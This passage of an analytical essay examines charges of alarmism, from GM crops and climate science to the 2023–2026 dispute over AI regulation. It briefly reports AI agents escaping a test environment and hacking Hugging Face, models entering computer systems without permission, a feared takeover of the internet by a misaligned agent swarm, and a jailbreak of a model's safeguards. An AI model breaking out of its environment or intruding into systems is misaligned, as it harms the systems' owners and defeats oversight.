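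Some scientists who favoured GM crops reacted fiercely, as the journalist Emily Waltz described in *Nature* in 2009. According to The Ecologist's *GM lobby just as militant as opposition*, Rosi-Marshall said the response "went through your jugular", and other scientists complained of "knee-jerk, partisan and emotional" tactics. Researchers who thought the results preliminary still considered them valuable.

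The critics did have scientific objections. The larvae had eaten leaves from different maize varieties, which might have differed in more than the toxin, and nobody had measured the dose. The paper's summary also reported "unexpected ecosystem-scale consequences", though even Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a German group critical of GM crops, acknowledges that the findings rested mainly on laboratory tests.

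The paper also influenced policy. Germany's agriculture minister cited it, among other studies, when she banned a type of Bt maize in April 2009. Biofortified's *even scientists make mistakes* (2008), a blog post by a supporter of GM crops, called the paper "now-discredited" and blamed it for a French ban that farmers expected to cost them €10 million. Critics had good reason to check a study with such high stakes closely, but could have done so without attacking the people who wrote it.

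Both "discredited" and "ecosystem-scale consequences" now look too strong. Later laboratory studies disagreed about whether the Cry1Ab toxin harms caddisflies. Bull, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing morphological, developmental, and genetic responses of Hydropsychid caddisflies to Cry1Ab exposure*, examined 1,862 larvae from 25 Midwestern streams. In most comparisons, larvae from streams containing the toxin did not differ from the rest, though young larvae of one species were smaller. Water temperature and stream width mattered more. The result does not directly overturn the 2007 experiments, which used different kinds of caddisfly.

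It is harder to find out whether the attacks kept other people quiet. Ignacio Chapela, the Berkeley ecologist who had reported spliced genes in Mexican maize, told *Nature* that young people were avoiding the field because they were "discouraged by what they see". Chapela had been through a similar fight, so he knew what it was like but was hardly neutral. Tank, at least, was not driven out, since she co-wrote the 2026 study. *Effect of Bt toxin Cry1Ab on two freshwater caddisfly shredders* credits the 2007 paper with drawing attention to freshwater life, but notes that only a few studies followed. Fear of attack could explain that, but so could a lack of money or interest.

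### Climate scientists and the fear of crying wolf

Critics have accused climate scientists of alarmism for decades, and some of the older forecasts can now be checked. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) reviewed several such checks and concluded that the UN's climate panel had understated changes more often than it had exaggerated them. In 2001, for example, the panel projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. But the panel's first report predicted too much warming, and its next three were about right on temperature.

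Brysse and her colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". To look for its causes, they conducted interviews between 2008 and 2011 with scientists who studied the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet.

The charge may have changed NASA's behaviour in 1992. That February the agency warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic in the spring. Its scientists had measured high levels of a chlorine compound involved in destroying ozone, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole formed. The *Washington Times* called the warning "the cry of the apocalyptic" and hoped that fewer people would listen next time. A scientist at another federal agency suggested it was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman then said the agency would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". But NASA's forecast had been wrong, so embarrassment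 might have made the agency more cautious even if nobody had called it alarmist.

Two interviewees described self-censorship more directly. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists often published climate forecasts that were milder than their best guesses, because they wanted to stay credible. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist, said that industry's attacks on Ben Santer, a lead author of the panel's 1995 report, had made later authors much more careful. Both men were describing other scientists, and nobody has measured how common such self-censorship is.

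Brysse and colleagues think that fear of the charge is a smaller cause of understatement than the habits of science. Scientists learn to be restrained and unemotional, and they demand more evidence for a dramatic claim than for a dull one. Geologists were slow to accept that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, although no industry or political party had a stake in the question. The climate panel also draws its authors from many countries, so American politics cannot explain the whole pattern. Because scientific habits and political attacks both encourage understatement, it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

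Some of the understatement may have had a more ordinary cause, the limits of the panel's models. In 2007 the panel projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, but it left out any rapid acceleration in ice loss because its models could not predict it. Several of the authors said this was the best judgement they could make at the time. Soon afterwards, some individual scientists gave estimates as high as two metres.

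These findings may not apply to biotechnology. Scientists warned about gene splicing in 1974 and about mirror life in 2024 before anyone had seen any harm, so a preference for understatement evidently does not stop every dramatic warning.

The evidence about AI researchers is weaker still. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts the arguments people make about AI risk, found six speakers who blamed complacency or denial for delaying work on safety. They argued in part that researchers and institutions censor themselves because the risks are unsettling. But the speakers were accusing other people, and they didn't mention fear of being called alarmist. It would be more useful to ask AI researchers in confidence whether they had ever held back a warning, and why.

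### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Adam Thierer claims that panics leave the public less willing to believe the next warning. Tornado warnings offer a way to check this, because about three quarters of those issued in the United States over one five-year period were false alarms. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of a warning what they had done. People were less likely to take protective action in counties with more false alarms, yet they did not think false alarms were more common there. They may have learned from experience without keeping count, or those counties may have differed in some other way.

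In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used differences in false-alarm rates across the United States to look for an effect on deaths and injuries. Trainor and colleagues report that in this line of research, high false-alarm rates raised casualties by 29 to 40 per cent. But earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes mostly found no such effect.

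An experiment can rule out differences between counties. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost a little, but not salting cost much more if the temperature fell below freezing. A computer program advised them, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salting unnecessarily. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the researchers tested 354 people and found a moderate "cry wolf" effect.

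When a program advised people on whether to salt roads, cutting its false alarms slightly made no significant difference to whether they followed the advice or how well they decided. Cutting false alarms a lot made their decisions worse. The program can avoid false alarms only by recommending salt less often, so it also misses more freezing nights. Critics who want fewer false alarms about technology face the same problem, because a higher standard for warnings will also suppress some true ones.

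Telling people the probability of freezing worked better, improving both their decisions and their willingness to follow advice. In a similar experiment, *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* found that flat recommendations lost more credibility because they implied a certainty the forecaster did not have. A mild night does not disprove a forecast of a 20 per cent chance of frost. Safety advocates could also protect their credibility by giving probabilities, provided they have some basis for the numbers.

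Missing a danger can also reduce trust, as happened with mad cow disease. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that failing to warn of a volcanic eruption can severely damage trust in institutions.

None of these figures applies directly to technology. Participants in the salting experiment soon learned whether a warning had been right, and then received dozens more. A warning about mirror bacteria or advanced AI may not be proved right or wrong for decades, so the public has much less chance to learn from a speaker's record and might rely more on what other people say about the speaker. If so, an accusation of alarmism could matter more for technology than for weather, but these experiments cannot confirm that.

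These studies varied how often a source was wrong, not whether anyone had called it alarmist. To test the label's effect, researchers could show everyone the same warning and tell half of them that a critic had called its author an alarmist or a "doomer", a common insult in the AI dispute. They could then compare how many people in each group believed the warning. The historical cases are a poor substitute because they don't isolate the label's effect. When the bills to regulate gene splicing failed in the 1970s, Congress was hearing talk of hysteria, receiving new safety data and facing a well-organised lobby all at once.

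### Do frightening messages backfire?

Critics of precaution sometimes argue that protective measures create fear. *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* describes two experiments on electromagnetic fields like those mobile phones produce. In the first, people who read about precautionary measures felt more threatened than people who did not, apparently because they took the measures as a sign that the danger might be real. In the second, where the precautionary measure was public participation, the increase in fear was too small to be statistically significant, but people had less trust in the protection of their health. These results give the critics some support, but they do not show that governments should avoid precautions, because greater fear is a mistake only if it exceeds the actual risk.

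Frightening messages can also fail to move people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about human extinction had the least potential to mobilise them, in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. This gives advocates some reason to think that talk of extinction is a poor way to build a movement, but it does not show that such talk puts people off.

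A more specific complaint about AI warnings is that talk of future catastrophe distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. A 2023 *Nature* editorial quoted by Price made this complaint, calling stories about existential risk "fearmongering". In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments in 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans.

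Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

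The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing those harms, though the effect was weaker in the third.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of tests, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third, larger experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction that could easily have been chance. Participants in all groups thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

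Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence that reading about AI catastrophe does not make people stop caring about present harms, at least in the short term. The effects on fear were also modest, so there is little sign that a few alarming headlines cause panic. But the experiments measured opinions after a single set of headlines, and years of coverage could have a different effect.

The experiments also cannot show where legislators, journalists and funders, who have limited time and money, direct their attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, citing an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented harms out of view. A legislature might neglect biased hiring software because it had spent the year on extinction risk, even if every voter still cared about both.

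In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues found the causal steps in the claim about institutions poorly supported. For example, some critics say that talk of existential risk has increased investment in AI. Swoboda and his colleagues think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which sped up development and so increased the worry. They add that more investment could also pay for work on present harms. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, so he has an interest in the answer. Even so, the critics need evidence that money or legislative time was diverted from present harms to catastrophic risks, such as a comparison of budgets or bills before and after the warnings became prominent.

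## How has the charge been used in the dispute over AI?

In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, gave its annual Luddite Award to scientists and public figures, the best known being Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who had warned that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. The award is named after the English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s. According to The Independent's *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, the "alarmists" won 27 per cent of a public vote. ITIF (2015) had put them on a list of ten nominees that also included campaigners against GM food.

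ITIF (2016) said the winners had "stirred fear and hysteria", which could hold back AI by discouraging investment. Its president, Robert Atkinson, complained of "feverish hand-wringing", though he granted that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite. Musk was an odd choice. *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a post in ACM Ubiquity that calls the awards "dumb", recalls that the previous year's award had gone to state governments that stopped his car company, Tesla, from selling directly to customers. Musk had also helped to found OpenAI, now one of the leading AI companies, in December 2015. He was plainly not trying to stop the technology, though he could still have been wrong about the danger.

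ITIF's fear about investment did not come true. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 and have always presented it as the more cautious company. By June 2026 it was worth $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs many AI start-ups, made the charge at greater length in a June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". He borrowed an economist's distinction between Baptists, who supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol was harmful, and bootleggers, who profited from it by selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen thought the Baptists in the AI dispute were people who sincerely feared disaster, and the bootleggers were company bosses who would profit if regulation shut out start-ups and open-source models,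 which anyone can download and adapt. The distinction is useful because a sincere warning can still serve somebody's commercial interest.

Andreessen also asked what testable hypothesis the fear of an AI catastrophe was based on, and how anyone would know if the danger was getting close. These were fair questions in 2023, when the case for catastrophe rested mostly on theory.

Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, was less careful. It named existential risk and the precautionary principle among the ideas behind a long campaign of "demoralization", and called deaths "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them but was held back. Like the Nobel laureates who accused Greenpeace over Golden Rice, Andreessen gave no estimate of how many deaths any particular limit would cause. He also assumed that limits would fall on the systems that save lives, though a rule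 could delay a model capable of serious cyberattacks without delaying a program that reads X-rays.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, gave critics of precaution a specific proposal to attack. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that few or no existing models had reached. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, protect the model from theft, be able to shut down the copies they controlled, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, protected employees who raised concerns, and let the state's attorney general sue developers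 who broke the rules.

Some venture capital firms spread the claim that the bill would send start-up founders to jail. An early version did require developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, so a developer could have been prosecuted for knowingly lying to the state, but not for an honest mistake about a model's dangers. The bill would have had little effect on start-ups without $100 million to spend on training one model. In September 2024, after Wiener had removed the perjury clause, Malihe Alikhani and Aidan Kane wrote for the Brookings Institution that the jail claim was one of several misrepresentations of the bill.

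Other objections were more serious. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the bill would hurt open-source and academic work because developers would hesitate to release models if they could be liable for what other people did with them. (Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's start-up, but her argument doesn't depend on that.) Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, thought governments should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, much as Henry Miller wanted regulators to judge a crop by its traits. Several critics also pointed out that nobody yet had reliable tests for the dangers developers would have to rule out, and a duty of reasonable care is hard to meet when experts disagree about what it involves.

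Most of the big companies opposed SB 1047, which weakens the claim that it was their attempt to shut out small ones. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it. OpenAI warned that it could drive engineers out of California and said such rules should come from the federal government. Musk supported the bill. Anthropic first asked for changes that would weaken pre-harm enforcement, got several of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

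Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto letter, he objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He mentioned the harm to innovation, but he did not call the warnings alarmist, and he wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection could have justified a broader law. The letter therefore doesn't show that the charge of alarmism defeated the bill, though he had heard that charge during months of lobbying.

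### Sacks against Anthropic

The charge became official American policy in February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." Britain had hosted the first of these summits in 2023 to discuss AI safety, but Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity instead. He added that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

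In October 2025, after Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that some fear of AI was appropriate, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied on X that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

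Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a week later. He pointed out that the California law Anthropic had just supported, a lighter successor to SB 1047, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He also said it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm start-ups, since many of its customers were start-ups. This was a good answer about small companies that build products on other people's models, but it applied less to Anthropic's direct rivals.

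The quarrel resumed in August 2026. Gavin Baker, an investor, said on Sacks's podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, notes that Amodei himself did not address the quotation in his long reply, which Sacks quickly pointed out. Because Baker was repeating what others had told him, outsiders have little evidence of whether Amodei said it.

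Baker also blamed Amodei for the public's dislike of AI, which had fed opposition to new data centres. Amodei attributed the dislike to "a crisis of trust" and said the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their promises. He said Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed the leading companies and helped smaller ones. Sacks answered that a federal agency for AI would make models queue for approval, like drivers at the Department of Motor Vehicles, while China went ahead. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that some of China's AI rules are already stricter than America's. The restaurants show that a regulated industry can stay competitive, but they don't usually have to wait for an inspection before serving each new dish. The strength of Sacks's objection depends on how long testing would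 take.

### September 2026

By then, some incidents had supported the warnings. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had also got into real computer systems without permission.

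On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two firms were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight and that he denied they were a "marketing stunt". According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development.

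Four days later Amodei himself called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He acknowledged that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal damage. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable, equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast partly answers Andreessen's question, because it gives a mechanism and a period. But since it covers only what could happen, a year without such an attack would weaken it without refuting it.

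The plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, to check safety work and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, governments would seek a wider agreement with countries such as China. In 2023, Amodei had thought a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thought an extra year or two would be valuable. Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea.

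President Trump responded on 14 September with a series of posts calling the danger a hoax. "I am the Hoax Buster," he wrote. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he compared fears of AI with warnings about climate change. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump then telephoned a technology conference during an interview with Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for AI, and assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". Sacks and his fellow podcasters had already suggested that the alarm was a "psyop", a coordinated deception tied to the coming elections.

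"Hoax" is a poor word for this because the Hugging Face attack happened, OpenAI had stopped some of its work because of it, and people with a great deal to lose were calling their employer reckless. None of that shows that AI will kill everyone, or that Hubinger's odds of about one in ten are right. Trump could reasonably have argued that the companies were drawing very large conclusions from an incident that did little damage.

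### Accusers who disagree with one another

Trump and Sacks mainly object that limits on AI would make the United States lose its lead over China. They treat the danger as small or invented, and they argue that others will go ahead anyway.

Many of the companies' other critics want more regulation but object to who is asking for it. Matt Stoller, a campaigner against monopolies, wrote that AI executives had "engineered a slow-motion panic" just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) accepts that the technology is improving and that some dangerous things have happened, but sees a greater danger in letting its makers decide how to govern it. The conservative columnist Ann Coulter (2026) made a similar charge the same week in *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!*, arguing that AI companies benefit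 from alarmism.

Coxon's role in setting off the panic weakens Stoller's account of it. Coxon had just quit his job and accused two companies by name, which an executive planning a share sale would not obviously want. Stoller also introduced Hubinger as "another 20-something Anthropic employee", without mentioning that he runs the relevant research.

Paul Barrett, a writer on technology policy, thinks talk of extinction diverts attention from harms that AI already causes or assists, including fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) calls the executives' warnings a "misdirection play" that lets them avoid regulating themselves and delays government oversight. Experiments have found little sign that reading about catastrophe makes the public care less about present harms, but Barrett's complaint is about what companies and Congress do. He proposes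 starting with small, concrete rules against present dangers, partly as practice for drastic measures later, which many safety advocates could accept.

These accusations are hard to reconcile. ITIF said in 2016 that frightening talk would scare investors away. Critics who accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing" say that such talk attracts investors, because a machine powerful enough to end the world must be powerful enough to run a business. Investors have not stayed away, but Anthropic's products are a simpler explanation for that, since its annualised revenue had reached $65 billion by August. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how lawyers would describe the possible end of civilisation in the risk disclosures a company must give investors.

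The critics also disagree about the purpose of the warnings. Sacks believes Anthropic wants to bring about heavy regulation, while Barrett believes the executives want to prevent it. Both could be partly right if a company wants some rules and not others, but then the argument has to be about particular rules.

### Do the people giving the warnings believe them?

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has long taken the risk of AI catastrophe seriously, gave the fullest answer to the claim about motive. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he points out that people with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. People who care about the subject may have been more likely to answer, and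 their opinions don't establish the size of the risk, but most of those surveyed were academics, who would gain little from a rise in Anthropic's share price.

Others gave the warning after leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions too. Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, and says neither had ties to a major AI company. That is wrong about Hinton, who belongs with the people who resigned, since he had been working at Google, as Alexander himself mentions. The third winner, Yann LeCun, isn't worried, and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's fears because of his financial interest should discount LeCun's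 confidence for the same reason.

The dates are even harder to reconcile with a marketing plan. Amodei took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race among AI companies and hoped they could cooperate. He was asking for much the same thing in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also mentions research on AI's risks that he joined in 2016.

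Alexander concludes that the stories about corporate plots are "clearly false", and his case that the warnings are sincere is much stronger than the case that they are not. But Amodei, who feared an AI race in 2017, now runs one of the companies leading it, and even a belief someone has held for years may shift a little once it becomes profitable.

### Who would gain from the rules?

The communications scholar Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei means what he writes. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its rivals when he made them, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". A company in the lead has an obvious reason to like an agreement that slows everyone down. Amodei presumably meant to be reassuring when he wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work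 "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but Karpf's complaint is that the proposals protect Anthropic's advantage.

Karpf is most convincing when he questions whether the outside evaluators would be independent. Bank supervisors get their power from the law, whereas Anthropic's evaluators would be there at the company's invitation. If they were paid as much as Anthropic's staff, the money would probably come from people invested in the company. If they were paid much less, many would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001. Amodei wants governments to require such access at other companies, but that requirement alone would not make the evaluators independent.

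The capture argument is much weaker when applied to small start-ups. SB 1047 applied only to models costing more than $100 million, and the law that succeeded it puts its main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. The companies with the most to fear are Anthropic's large competitors, which might have to adopt practices Anthropic already follows, and developers of open models. Once people have downloaded a model, its maker cannot recall it or switch it off, so a rule requiring control over every copy would effectively ban its release. Kahn reports that Amodei favours rules that "leave room" for open models, but how much room they would leave depends on the details.

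The worry that safety rules will protect established companies is realistic. In the GM crop industry, the cost of getting a crop approved protected companies that already had approved products, whether or not they had asked for the rules. A safety measure can likewise protect both the public and an established company. Legislators don't have to decide whether Amodei is sincere to reduce the advantage to established companies. They can exempt smaller firms, as California did, and choose and pay the evaluators themselves.

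### Who pays for the argument?

Sacks has described AI safety as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and safety groups do have rich supporters. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has given hundreds of millions of dollars to work on AI risk. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, and Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

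The opponents of regulation have at least as much money for elections. Leading the Future, a political fund, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Altman endorsed a slowdown in September 2026, a year after Brockman had begun financing a campaign against strict state laws, so OpenAI's leaders were on both sides. ITIF, which gave out the Luddite Award, has long taken money from technology companies.

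Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that campaigns for more accountability from AI companies, investigated the September backlash in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). He collected more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling safety advocates a "doomer cult" or linking them to the "woke left". The use of each line spiked just after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz or political groups that the industry supports, including Leading the Future. Others had no known connection with the industry.

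The spike is weak evidence of coordination, because a story that 100 million people have seen will prompt many critics to respond at once without anybody organising them. Johnston also searched for accounts promoting the attacks, so his sample cannot show how common such views were among everyone else. But the ties he found are real and embarrassing for anyone who uses funding to discredit the other side, since, as he says, the accusation applies to the accusers as well as their targets.

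### Companies accused of alarmism

In AI, the heads of some of the most valuable companies in the world warn about the technology they sell. In the biotechnology disputes, companies such as Monsanto usually complained about alarmism and did not warn of disaster from their own products. The closest parallel is the 1974 letter on gene splicing, whose signatories included the inventors of the technique. But they were university scientists, and one of them, Herbert Boyer, did not co-found Genentech until two years later.

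This makes both sides of the argument harder to judge. The companies know more about their systems than anyone outside, so their warnings deserve attention even from people who distrust them. But outsiders cannot easily check these warnings, and the companies gain from some of the remedies. Their motives are also harder to infer. Trump could ask why executives would want rules that might cripple their own businesses, while Stoller took their request for rules as a sign that the rules would help them.

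The signatories of the 1974 letter answered suspicions about their motives by postponing their own experiments. Barrett asks Amodei to show similar restraint by slowing his own company if he thinks AI companies must slow down. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did, but he left limits on the pace of development to an agreement with those rivals. His reason, which every other company in the race can also give, is that a careful company that drops back alone may hand the lead to a careless one.

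## Have warnings about AI slowed it down?

Warnings about AI have held back a few products for weeks or months, but there is little sign that they have slowed the technology as a whole. They could slow research, the release of new models, investment or use, and slowing one need not slow the others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, to only 12 partner companies at first, because it thought a general release too dangerous. The public got a version with more safeguards, Fable 5, about two months later, on 9 June. Meanwhile, investors were giving Anthropic more money than ever. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company raised $65 billion.

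### What the rules require

In September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, a narrower successor to the bill he had vetoed. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes their duties. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish each year how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Every covered developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before releasing a new frontier model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not punish employees who report catastrophic risks.

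The law doesn't require companies to get permission to train or release a model. Legislators left out the parts of the earlier bill most likely to cause delay, including requirements for safety protocols before training, a shutdown capability and yearly outside audits. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about a millionth of Anthropic's valuation in May 2026. Writing the reports takes staff time, but the law gives a company almost no reason to postpone a launch.

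SB 53 may be too narrow to do even what it was meant to do. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. Under the law, losing control of a model counts only if someone is hurt or property suffers major damage. Ziosi and a dozen co-authors (2026) defend the general approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. They argue that governments that act early may entrench bad rules and governments that wait may leave people exposed, so a law that produces evidence is a sensible first step. That is a good argument for reporting rules, but only if the rules cover incidents like the Hugging Face attack. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

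The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is much broader. It bans a few uses. Since August 2025 it has required makers of general-purpose models to document them, and makers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks. It places the heaviest duties on makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or marks exams. These makers must manage risks, keep detailed records and make sure a person can oversee the system.

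Those high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but five weeks earlier EU governments gave final approval to a postponement. The Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products. National authorities also got until August 2027 to set up "sandboxes", where companies can try out AI under supervision. The same law tightened other rules. It bans AI tools that make nude images of real people, from December 2026, and gives companies less time to start marking AI-generated content.

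The Council called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union", which suggests that the argument about innovation had worked. But the law firm Cooley points out that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready, so, as with GM crops, firms faced a rule without knowing how to satisfy it. Either way, companies have not yet had to meet the high-risk duties, so those duties can have slowed AI only by making people cautious in advance.

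### The June withdrawal

The most abrupt interruption so far came from the US government. The week Fable came out, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about something else, and they asked him to tell the Treasury secretary. He did, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

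The next day the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

Anthropic now argued that the government was overreacting. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow and said that other public models could find the same minor flaws. It warned that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company still supported regulation, and repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

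It is hard to tell whether safety was the real motive, because the government never published the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that no other department had reviewed it. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency controls before Fable's launch, and that officials suspected a South Korean company with access to Mythos of having ties to China.

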